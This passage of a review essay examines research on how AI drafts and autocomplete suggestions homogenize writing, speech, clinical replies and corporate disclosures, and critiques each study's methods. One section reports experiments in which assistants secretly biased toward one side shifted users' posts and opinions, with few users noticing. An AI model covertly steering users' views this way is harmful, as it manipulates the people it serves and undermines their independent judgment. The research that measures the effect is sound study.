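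Clinicians also choose which drafts to use, and they seem to choose fairly well. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a language model look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's hospitals. The 132 drafts (8%) that clinicians had used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the rest. The used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer, though subtle ones, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common.

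We would expect this from automation bias, but the evidence for the second half is very weak. The drafts clinicians used contained only 36 errors, so the reported increase in any given subtle fault is at most one or two cases. The model that found the errors matched a physician's full set of labels for only half of the 100 drafts the physician checked. The analysis also covers the drafts rather than the messages sent, so clinicians may have corrected some of these faults before replying.

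Clinicians use few of the drafts, so few pairs of messages both start from one, which limits how much drafts can have made clinicians' messages alike so far. But most of these figures are for drafts written by GPT-4, and clinicians like newer models' drafts better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where the replies came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the hospital systems' drafts less.

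Better drafts contain fewer mistakes, but clinicians may also read them less carefully. In the 2026 survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals reported checking an average of 70% of AI-written documents line by line, and those who trusted the output more checked less thoroughly. The respondents were mostly writing discharge summaries and referral letters, so clinicians may check messages to patients differently.

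### How much clinicians differ without drafts

Whether drafts reduce variety depends on how varied clinicians' replies were before. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies, written between 2020 and 2024, from a rural American health system. The study estimates how much clinicians would edit drafts rather than observing them do it because, according to the paper, the hospital network didn't allow the team's models on live messages and was not an early adopter of the technology. Dartmouth's own account of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, nevertheless describes the portal as one that uses AI drafts.

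Seegmiller and colleagues used most of the archive for training and tested drafts on three sets totalling 700 messages. They compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. A language model looked for content that the clinician could have kept from the draft. Anything the draft lacked counted as an addition, and any leftover sentence counted as a deletion. The score is:

score = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

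If a draft has eight sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match the draft, the clinician would have to delete six sentences and add two. The score is 4/12, or 0.33, which the researchers interpret as 33% less editing.

The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26. Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and Seegmiller and colleagues treated each one's reply as a draft for the others. These replies scored 0.24, so a colleague's reply would have saved about as little editing as the model's. One of the clinicians was a physician and two were nurses, so some of the difference between their replies reflects their jobs. But the result fits the low agreement among the Boston oncologists, and it means that clinicians' replies vary enough for drafts to make them much more alike.

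They did contain some repetition, though, because busy clinicians often inserted "dot phrases", which are stock passages such as instructions to call a COVID-19 hotline.

The team's training method, called TADPOLE, is closer to teaching a model a house style, although Dartmouth describes it as adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate. The researchers first trained a model on about 144,000 replies pooled from many clinicians. They then had another model write an improved and a worsened version of each of 8,000 replies from the trained model, by adding or removing one of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or a backup plan. Finally, they used preference training to make the improved versions more probable.

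This training does not distinguish one doctor from another. Models trained this way wrote replies closer to what clinicians wrote on average, and the best TADPOLE model, although small, scored 0.25, almost as high as Gemini. But if every doctor in the hospital used it, its drafts would pull them all towards the same pooled style and list of themes. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that drafting tools need to adapt to individual clinicians, which would mean training or prompting each doctor's tool with that doctor's own replies.

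Without special training or prompting, the smaller models asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. The test's design partly explains the gap in questions, because many of the clinicians' replies came from paid experts who filled in a separate box for each theme. Only about 5% of the replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients asked about symptoms, so on this point the drafts resembled hurried everyday practice.

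A draft can leave out an important question. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet while on the medicine. A physician replaced that with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

### When agreement helps patients

Some disagreement between doctors helps no one. One of the eye surgeons told Sharma and colleagues that some surgeons ask patients to return the day after surgery and others the following week, while the hospital would want them all to give the same answer. If a draft supplies the hospital's guideline and the guideline is right, patients are better off when every surgeon accepts it. But if the same surgeons had accepted the draft's six-hour fast, their advice would have been just as consistent, and patients would have fasted unnecessarily.

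Kappa can't distinguish these two situations. Suppose 10 out of 100 messages need a same-day response. Two doctors working alone each flag eight of the ten as urgent but overlook different ones, and neither raises a false alarm. They then receive drafts and send them unedited:

| Source of the replies | Urgent messages each doctor flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Drafts that flag all ten | 10 of 10 | 1 |
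| Drafts that flag only five | 5 of 10 | 1 |

Agreement becomes perfect in both cases, although the first set of drafts protects two more patients per doctor and the second endangers three more.

To tell better advice from worse, researchers need experts who decide what each reply should contain without seeing the draft. Chen and colleagues reported no such standard for the oncologists' edited replies, so a kappa of 0.52 could reflect better advice, worse advice or some of each. Sharma and colleagues came closer by having other surgeons rate every answer without knowing how it was written. The raters scored the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and complete than those the surgeons wrote from scratch. They judged 14 of the 144 unaided answers harmful, compared with 7 of those written by editing a draft directly and 5 of those that the model revised on instruction. Shared drafts therefore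 probably improved the advice, on average, for routine questions about a common operation. The unaided answers were only about a quarter as long as the assisted ones, so part of the improvement may have come from covering more.

Omissions are a particular problem for kappa because it counts two replies as agreeing when both leave something out. The drafts in Boston were less likely than the oncologists to tell patients to come in. Whenever two oncologists followed a draft and both left out that instruction, they agreed on that item, even if the patient needed to be seen. Researchers should report separately how often both replies lack something that the independent experts consider necessary.

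## How far convergence reaches across cultures, companies and unassisted speech

Support agents or clinicians who share a tool usually also share an employer, with the same rules and customers. To see how far convergence reaches beyond a single workplace, researchers have studied people who have little in common except the models they might use: volunteers in two countries, writers whose texts are in public archives, executives at rival companies and podcast guests. Few of these people received suggestions from an employer, and in most cases nobody recorded whether they saw any.

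### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 118 people paid through the online platform Prolific. Sixty had lived all their lives in India and 58 in the United States. They were not doing their own jobs, and some of them saw suggestions as they wrote. Each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth, the only one that resembled office work, asked a boss for two weeks' leave.

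The software randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive sentence completions from GPT-4o. Whenever a writer paused, a completion of up to ten words appeared in grey, and pressing Tab accepted it. Writers accepted only 12% of the completions they saw, and most of those they rejected disappeared within half a second because the writers kept typing. Yet the model's wording made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. When a tool offers a completion at every pause, writers can reject most completions and still get about half their words from the model.

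Agarwal and colleagues turned each text into an embedding and compared texts on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 when neither writer had suggestions and 0.54 when both did. The table gives the increase in similarity for each kind of pair, in standard deviations, relative to comparable pairs in which neither writer had suggestions.

| Pair of writers | Increase in similarity |
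|---|---|
| Two Indians, both with suggestions | 0.26 |
| Two Americans, both with suggestions | 0.33 |
| An Indian and an American, both with suggestions | 0.44 |
| An Indian with suggestions and an American without | 0.22 |
| An American with suggestions and an Indian without | 0.12 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the model moved Indians towards American writing more than the reverse. Indians' heavier use of the model may explain part of the difference. Their texts contained about 1.3 times as much of the model's wording as the Americans' texts did, but shifted about 1.8 times as far. The table also suggests that Indians were doing more than adopting an American style. Their move towards Americans' unassisted writing accounts for half of the 0.44. Much of the rest appears only when both writers use the model, as we would expect if both groups were also moving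 towards the model's own style.

The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. The main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although 118 people wrote all the texts.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on pairs. They trained one program to tell Indian from American authors in the unassisted texts and another to do so in the assisted texts. Accuracy was 90.6% for the unassisted texts and 83.5% for the assisted ones. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with the 55% that guessing "Indian" every time would have scored on the assisted emails. These email percentages are rough because there were so few emails, but the gap is large. The second program learned from assisted texts, so its lower accuracy can't be explained by the suggestions merely giving each group a new style that was just as easy to recognize.

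Better grammar doesn't explain the result, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, as measured by a grammar checker. Suggestions also widened the Indians' vocabulary within each text until it matched the Americans', so the two groups became more alike even though individual texts became more varied.

Specific detail often disappeared from texts written with suggestions. One Indian participant, writing without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unassisted text on biryani described the Malabar style, its nutmeg, and the raita, lemon pickle and date chutney that go with it, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Different people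 wrote these texts, so the examples illustrate the kind of detail that was lost but not how often it was lost.

The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first public figure it suggested. Three of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the assisted texts and 54% of the unassisted ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. There is much better evidence that suggestions changed how people wrote than that they changed what people chose to write about.

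Suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 seconds to 180 for Indian writers (35%) and from 232 to 161 for American writers (30%). The two reductions didn't differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless argue that Americans benefited more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. But that measure divides writers' total speed, rather than their gain in speed, by the number of suggestions they accepted. Americans were already faster without suggestions and accepted fewer of them, so they would score higher even if each suggestion saved everyone the same time.

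Earlier experiments, including Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), studied the same problem within a single culture. According to Sourati and colleagues, controlled studies show that writing with a model can make different authors' styles more similar.

### Stories, news and research papers

The 2026 study by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers more than 880,000 texts. Its headline figure, a 21% to 50% reduction in the variance of writing complexity, comes from the rewriting experiment described earlier, which used only 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts. The effect depended on the task. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and archive that the study reports in detail. It rose by 23% in the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

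Most of the 880,000 texts belong to a separate analysis of trends over time. It covers about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts. Many of the reporters and researchers were writing as part of their jobs, but no record shows which of them saw suggestions. Sourati and colleagues estimated each month's AI use with a detector called Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. It is unclear how well Binoculars handles text that a person and a model wrote together, such as a suggestion that a worker has edited.

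In all three archives, the variance of writing complexity fell faster after ChatGPT's release than its earlier trend predicted. Variance among the abstracts was already falling, and after the release it fell almost three times as fast. In the news articles, variance dropped immediately, but its later changes didn't clearly follow changes in AI use. For the abstracts and the Reddit stories, however, AI use in earlier months helped predict variance in later ones.

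The Reddit result is fragile. It relies on AI use up to 20 months earlier, but only 24 of the 83 months of data come after ChatGPT's release. The statistical model also has almost as many terms for past AI use as it has spare data points.

The trends can't show which people used AI. Variance could have fallen because people who used AI wrote alike, because others imitated what they read, or because different people were posting. The rewriting experiment shows that a model can make a set of texts less varied, and the archives show that writing became less varied while AI use grew, but neither shows how much of the change in the archives was due to models' effect on text.

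Sourati and colleagues also trained programs on original texts to guess facts about the authors, such as age group and political party, and then tested them on rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and for age groups it fell almost to chance. The programs more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats. As with the Indian texts, the rewritten versions seem to have shifted towards the style of a particular kind of author rather than a neutral average. This is a weaker test than Agarwal and colleagues used, though, because the programs had learned only from original texts. It also measures how authors sounded, not whether their opinions shifted.

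Other researchers count the words that models overuse. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) studies news writing, which is paid work, although again nobody knows which journalists used AI. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with that meaning were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages.

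Juzek then checked whether each language's top 20 model words had become more common in real news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They had in 26 of the 34 languages, and had become less common in the other eight. The average change across all 34 was +15%, and the largest rise was 89%, in Romanian. By contrast, words that the model and journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers the full text of 2.5 million research papers and finds changes in the use of particular words, not across the whole vocabulary. "Underscore" and "establish" became more common, while plain words such as "good" and "happen" declined. The change was strongest in computer science and almost absent in mathematics.

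A word can spread without making writing more alike, a distinction central to Han's (2026) *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*. If a rare word such as "delve" replaces some uses of a common one such as "explore", writing becomes more varied. A support tool's new opening could have the same effect at first. Juzek reports that research on English news has found greater use of the models' vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles have become more alike.

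### What companies tell investors

Public companies' quarterly conference calls with investors allow a comparison between prepared and unprepared language. Executives first read out a presentation and then answer questions live. The same people discuss the same results within about an hour, but AI can help them polish only the presentation.

*Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?* (Ammann, 2026) describes a study of these calls by Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and colleagues at two other American universities. They found that different companies' presentations had become very similar, while the live answers stayed distinct. Huang and colleagues infer the role of AI from this contrast, since the transcripts don't show whether the speakers, or the staff who wrote for them, had used suggestions. But companies were writing their presentations in advance, often in stock phrases,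 long before ChatGPT, so the inference depends on how much the contrast has grown.

Share prices also reacted more negatively at first when a company's style was closer to other companies' styles. Huang suggests that investors take such language for boilerplate and assume it contains little news about the company. Disappointing results could also explain the pattern, since they give executives a reason to choose bland wording and would have led investors to mark the shares down whatever the executives said.

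*More Than Human*, which used language models to detect AI-written language in the same kind of call from 2015 to 2024, gives a more favourable account. Calls with more of this language tended to have larger market responses to earnings announcements, smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and narrower gaps between the prices at which traders would buy and sell. The benefits were greatest where the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI text. A statistical method designed to separate cause from coincidence suggested that the AI language itself made the calls more informative.

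These results don't directly contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who measured whether investors were pleased. A "larger" response can be a rise or a fall, so it measures how much investors learned. The two studies also count different things. An executive who uses AI to explain a confusing quarter more clearly helps investors even if the explanation sounds like everyone else's. Similarity does harm when common phrasing replaces facts that only the company could have supplied.

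Convergence also seems to have occurred in the sections of annual reports where American companies must describe the main risks they face. Esade's *When AI writes risk* summarizes a study of more than five million sentences from these sections between 2019 and 2024. Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardized, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After these sections were released, investors traded less, and share prices moved less and took longer to adjust.

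The type of document probably explains much of the disagreement. Investors get most of the news on an earnings call from the profit figures, which the wording helps them understand, but in a risk section they get it from the wording itself. They learn less about a company from a sentence about "evolving cyber threats", which any company could write, than from one about a supplier whose systems failed in March.

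All of this research depends on detecting AI text, which is hard in corporate prose. Esade reports that AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. A percentage increase requires a starting level, so the detector must have labelled some sentences AI-generated before November 2022, when few companies could have used such a tool. It probably also flags boilerplate that people wrote themselves. Boilerplate may therefore cause some of the harm attributed to AI.

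### Model words in podcasts and talks

The live answers on earnings calls suggest that executives don't sound alike when they have to improvise. But those answers don't show whether people pick up particular words from a model, since a speaker could adopt a few new words and keep a distinctive style. Written text is little help either, because a writer can paste in a word without adopting it. Researchers have therefore searched unscripted speech for words that models favor.

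In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) began by having OpenAI's models polish scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and scoring each word by how much more common it became. GPT-3.5 raised the odds that an abstract contained "delve" about 380-fold. "Underscore", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also scored near the top.

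They then collected podcasts, and in 2026 they extended the data to April of that year. They kept 824,634 episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and a program classified the speech as spontaneous. In tests, the program matched human ratings about 90% of the time. Many of the hosts and guests were talking about their work, but the study doesn't cover workers dealing with customers or colleagues, and nobody recorded whether a speaker had used ChatGPT.

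Yakura and colleagues used a weighted mix of other words to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. They chose words that the models neither favour nor avoid and whose use had followed a similar trend before the release, then set the weights so that the mix matched the earlier history of "delve". They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning, since a rise in "delve" could itself make "explore" less common. The table shows how far the actual use of "delve" differed from the estimate.

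| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, where speakers probably had less contact with AI text, "delve" was slightly less common than expected at the earlier date. Yakura and colleagues also ran the same test on 100 other words, and none diverged from its expected frequency as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts.

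Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Eight became less common, two of them clearly. Words that the models avoid did not become correspondingly less common, so the results do not show that the new words displaced old ones. Han reads them as evidence that speakers took up some of the models' words, not that speech as a whole became less varied.

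Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Academics often speak from a script or notes that a model may have helped write, so the talks are weaker evidence of carry-over into unassisted speech than the podcasts are.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, reached a more cautious conclusion. It compared 17 conversational science and technology podcasts before and after 2022, using about 11 million words from each period. Again, no one knows which speakers had used AI. Twenty of the 34 words on a published list of words associated with AI occurred in the recordings. As a control, the study counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve".

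On average, the AI-associated words became about 23% more common, while their synonyms became about 3% more common, an increase that could be chance. Fourteen of the AI-associated words rose, five of them significantly, and six fell. "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly, despite their reputation as typical AI words. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 32 uses to 47, too few to rule out chance. "Align" rose significantly, perhaps because guests on these shows now talk about aligning AI with human values.

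Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast in both periods, but the episodes changed in length, so Lex Fridman's interview show supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards. If its guests have always favoured words like "surpass" and "significant", part of the overall rise comes from their larger share of the sample, not from a change in how anyone speaks.

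### Were the words already spreading?

Many words now associated with AI were becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. Anderson and colleagues point out that these words may have entered a phase of rapid adoption, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the mid-2000s. On that view, the models learned to favour words that were already spreading, and at most sped up the process. Comparing word use in two periods can't rule this out. Comparing the words with their synonyms doesn't help much either, because a word that is coming into fashion normally spreads faster than its synonyms.

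The podcast study by Yakura and colleagues deals with this objection better, because each stand-in had to reproduce the word's rise or fall over the previous six years. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in each of 28 earlier months. The words that models use unusually often turned upwards only around the real release date. A few words might have become more common in late 2022 by coincidence, but it's unlikely that a whole group, chosen only because models use them so often, would have done so.

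The later decline of "delve" is also consistent with models influencing people, but it has two possible explanations. One is that OpenAI's newer models use the word less. GPT-4o raised its odds about 40-fold, while GPT-5 uses it less than people do. The other is that speakers may have started to avoid "delve" because it became notorious as a sign of AI writing. Han argues that the timing can't separate these explanations, since both changes happened at about the same time. Han suggests checking whether changes in people's word use follow each new model version after a delay, including for words that nobody has made fun of.

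Speakers used the word 11% to 35% less than expected, which suggests that avoidance explains at least part of the drop. If they had merely stopped hearing the word from models, we would expect them to return to their old habits. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have attracted less notice, stayed above their expected levels. Suggested wording may therefore last longest when nobody recognizes where it came from.

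An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a short exchange with a model can affect speech directly. They recruited 496 people through Prolific rather than studying workers who use a tool. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described a picture in writing, and the participant picked it out of six and then described it aloud. The software randomly chose which word the chatbot would use from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair".

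After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice. This is carry-over in the strict sense, because no suggestion was on the screen and each person had been randomly assigned the word they saw earlier.

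Speakers also routinely pick up each other's terms, and Yakura and colleagues describe the size of the chatbot's effect as comparable to that in human conversation. But millions of people can pick up the same term from one model. Even then, a few minutes of exposure might not reduce variety much. When participants later had to choose between the chatbot's word and the alternative, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. If people would otherwise divide evenly, that shift raises the chance that two of them choose the same word only from 50% to 53%. The experiment ended within a single session, so it did not test whether months of daily use would strengthen the effect or whether it would fade by the next morning.

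### Workers' own conversations

None of these speech studies recorded workers talking to customers, patients or colleagues. The earnings calls come closest, and their evidence leans against convergence, though executives rehearse for likely questions and speak to an unusual audience. Support agents who lost their tool in an outage kept much of their speed, but nobody analysed whether they also kept the tool's wording, even in their typed messages.

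The existing word lists would be of little use for studying service calls. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" occurred about four times per million words even after 2022. At that rate, an agent who speaks 750 words in a ten-minute call would say it about once in 300 calls, and probably less often, because people rarely use the word when discussing something like a billing error. Researchers would do better to build a list from the phrases that the agent's own tool suggests most often.

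Some employers may already have recordings that could show whether agents carry suggested wording into unassisted speech. Where the same agents answer chats with suggestions and phone calls without them, researchers could count the tool's phrases in the calls before and after it arrived, and compare the change with that of agents who only take calls. They would have to exclude calls with live prompts, since agents might be reading those phrases off the screen. They would also need to measure whether different agents' calls became more similar overall, because an agent can adopt a suggested phrase such as "Happy to help" without the workforce's calls converging.

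## Whether suggestions pass on a model's values

A worker who sends a suggested reply adopts its wording and often a decision as well. By sending "I'm so sorry about that, I'll refund you right away", the worker apologizes, accepts blame and chooses a remedy, when an equally competent agent might first have asked what happened. If a model consistently suggests one kind of decision, the workers who use its suggestions may start to favor that kind of decision too.

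### Values that researchers can test

A model's values here are its consistent leanings in cases where more than one answer would be acceptable. Errors, such as naming the wrong tax form, don't count. This definition doesn't require the model to believe or want anything. Researchers can test for these leanings by giving the model and unassisted workers the same cases and comparing their answers.

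| Kind of value | Two acceptable answers | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "I'm so sorry about the delay!" or "Your parcel will arrive on Friday." | Readers' ratings of warmth |
| Stance on a contested question | Social media is good for society, or it is bad | Position on a scale between the two views |
| Working norm | Solving a complaint alone or passing it to a supervisor | Share of complaints passed on |

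Working norms also cover when to apologize, refuse a request or warn of a risk.

A suggestion can change the message, the sender's opinion or the recipient's behavior, and each can change without the others. If a customer service agent sends a suggested apology for a late parcel, the message has changed, even if the agent thinks the apology was unnecessary. If the agent later decides, without seeing a suggestion, that late parcels deserve an apology, the agent's opinion has changed. If the customer drops a demand for compensation, the recipient's behavior has changed.

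### Tone

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested Google's ordinary suggested-reply buttons on pairs of paid online volunteers who discussed a policy issue by chat. In the first experiment, with 219 pairs, the software randomly decided whether each person had the buttons. Suggested replies made up about 14% of messages. Access to the buttons made a person's messages more positive by only 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers left out the suggested replies, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that the buttons made the messages people typed themselves more positive.

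The second experiment compared Google's buttons with no buttons and with two sets that the researchers had picked for their positive or negative tone. Among these 291 pairs, conversations with the negative set were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with either the positive set or Google's. Google's buttons had about the same effect as the positive set, but conversations with them weren't clearly more positive than conversations without any buttons. Neither experiment shows that Google's buttons changed tone much.

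Models that write whole paragraphs change tone more. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote short paragraphs on political proposals. Ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full text, and the person could edit the result. About 10,000 readers who didn't know AI was involved rated both versions. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry.

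Readers' impressions of the writers also became more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics they rated. People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6 points. All three models shifted impressions in broadly the same direction, so staff might come across as similarly upbeat in writing even if their employers choose different suppliers.

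### Stance and the writer's own opinion

In some of the best-known experiments on opinion, researchers biased the assistants on purpose. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others received sentence completions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

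Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the posts by about half a standard deviation. Posts finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most, so haste explains part of the effect. But posts by people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation.

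A survey after the task found that participants' own opinions had shifted less than half as much as their posts, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant's side, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

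Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues also used deliberately biased assistants in a newer pair of experiments. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the first experiment had 1,485 people write about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received completions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than people who wrote alone. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the whole effect of the suggestions.

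About 30% of the people offered completions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, but Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less from it, so they probably started out further from its view. That initial difference would tend to hide a shift towards the assistant rather than create one.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not change. Scientific American reports that this shift occurred on every topic. Warning people about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

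These experiments show that suggestions designed to change opinions can do so, but not how strongly ordinary products change them. Röttger and colleagues found that ordinary models made writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. That is a change in the message, and the study doesn't establish that the writers themselves became more extreme.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite effect. In their randomized trial, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, however they liked. About half of those 55 had it write much of their text. These heavy users were 69% more likely than the control group to write an essay that took neither side. They felt their essays were less in their own voice, but were just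 as satisfied with them.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it, so the 69% isn't a randomized result. People without a firm opinion may have let the model write more of their essays. If the light users and non-users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, access itself raised the number of neutral essays by about a third.

The two studies probably differ because the models received different instructions. Röttger and colleagues told the models what each writer thought, and the models argued for that view more forcefully. Someone who asks a model whether money brings happiness hasn't told it which side to take, so it may well cover both. A manager might therefore get a firmer refusal than intended after telling a model to reject a request, but a hedged reply after asking it what to say about the request.

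Asking a model only to correct a text doesn't reliably protect the writer's meaning either. Abdulhai and colleagues had three ordinary models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that America wasn't ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses it. In general, the edits pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. No one checked the models' edits, but a careful author might have caught the reversal.

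### Judgments at work

Politics seldom comes up in a support chat, so working norms matter more for most staff. The closest experiment concerns hiring. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, had 672 online participants evaluate two invented applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. One group received suggestions about Jennifer that the researchers had deliberately slanted towards competence ("analytical", "ambitious"), and another received suggestions slanted towards warmth ("supportive", "empathetic"). A third group received neutral suggestions about her. The suggestions about John were always neutral.

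Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions, and their evaluations of Jennifer closely followed the suggestions' slant, but their hiring decisions barely changed. Of the participants who saw competence words, 44% gave Jennifer the job, compared with 41% of those who saw neutral words and 39% of those who saw warmth words. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on salaries. Participants who saw neutral suggestions offered Jennifer $984 less than John on average. With competence words, the gap was $356, too small to distinguish from zero. But the gap also fell with warmth words, to $671, and failing to distinguish the $356 gap from zero doesn't show that it was smaller than the other two. The experiment gives good evidence that slanted suggestions can change how evaluators describe someone, but much weaker evidence that they change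 what evaluators decide.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2026. For each paper, a detection program had attributed one review to a person and the other to a model. Scores in the reviews attributed to a model averaged about a point higher. Those reviews focused less on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work and whether its methods would scale.

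Both reviews covered the same paper, so the papers' quality can't explain the difference. The reviewers' habits might explain it, since someone who lets a model write a review may also judge more generously or less carefully. Even so, these papers received reviews based on different priorities, and a conference that relied on such reviews would reward somewhat different research.

### How recipients respond

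Hohenstein and colleagues found signs that suggested replies affected the person who received them. People whose chat partners used more suggested replies wrote more positively, even when the researchers counted only the messages those people had typed themselves. The estimated rise is 0.21, on the scale from −1 to 1, if the partner went from using no suggested replies to using only suggested replies. At the actual rate of about 14%, the rise would be around 0.03. In the second experiment, the researchers found little difference in tone once they removed the suggested replies, so this effect is uncertain.

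People also rated partners who used more suggested replies as more cooperative. But they gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using them, and their suspicions were only loosely related to actual use. An agent who writes every word could therefore still lose a customer's goodwill if the messages sound automated.

In a test with real money, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence at a time and let them pass any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers tripled whatever they passed on, and the writer could return some of it. Readers passed on 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In a separate test with about 8,000 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs changed opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

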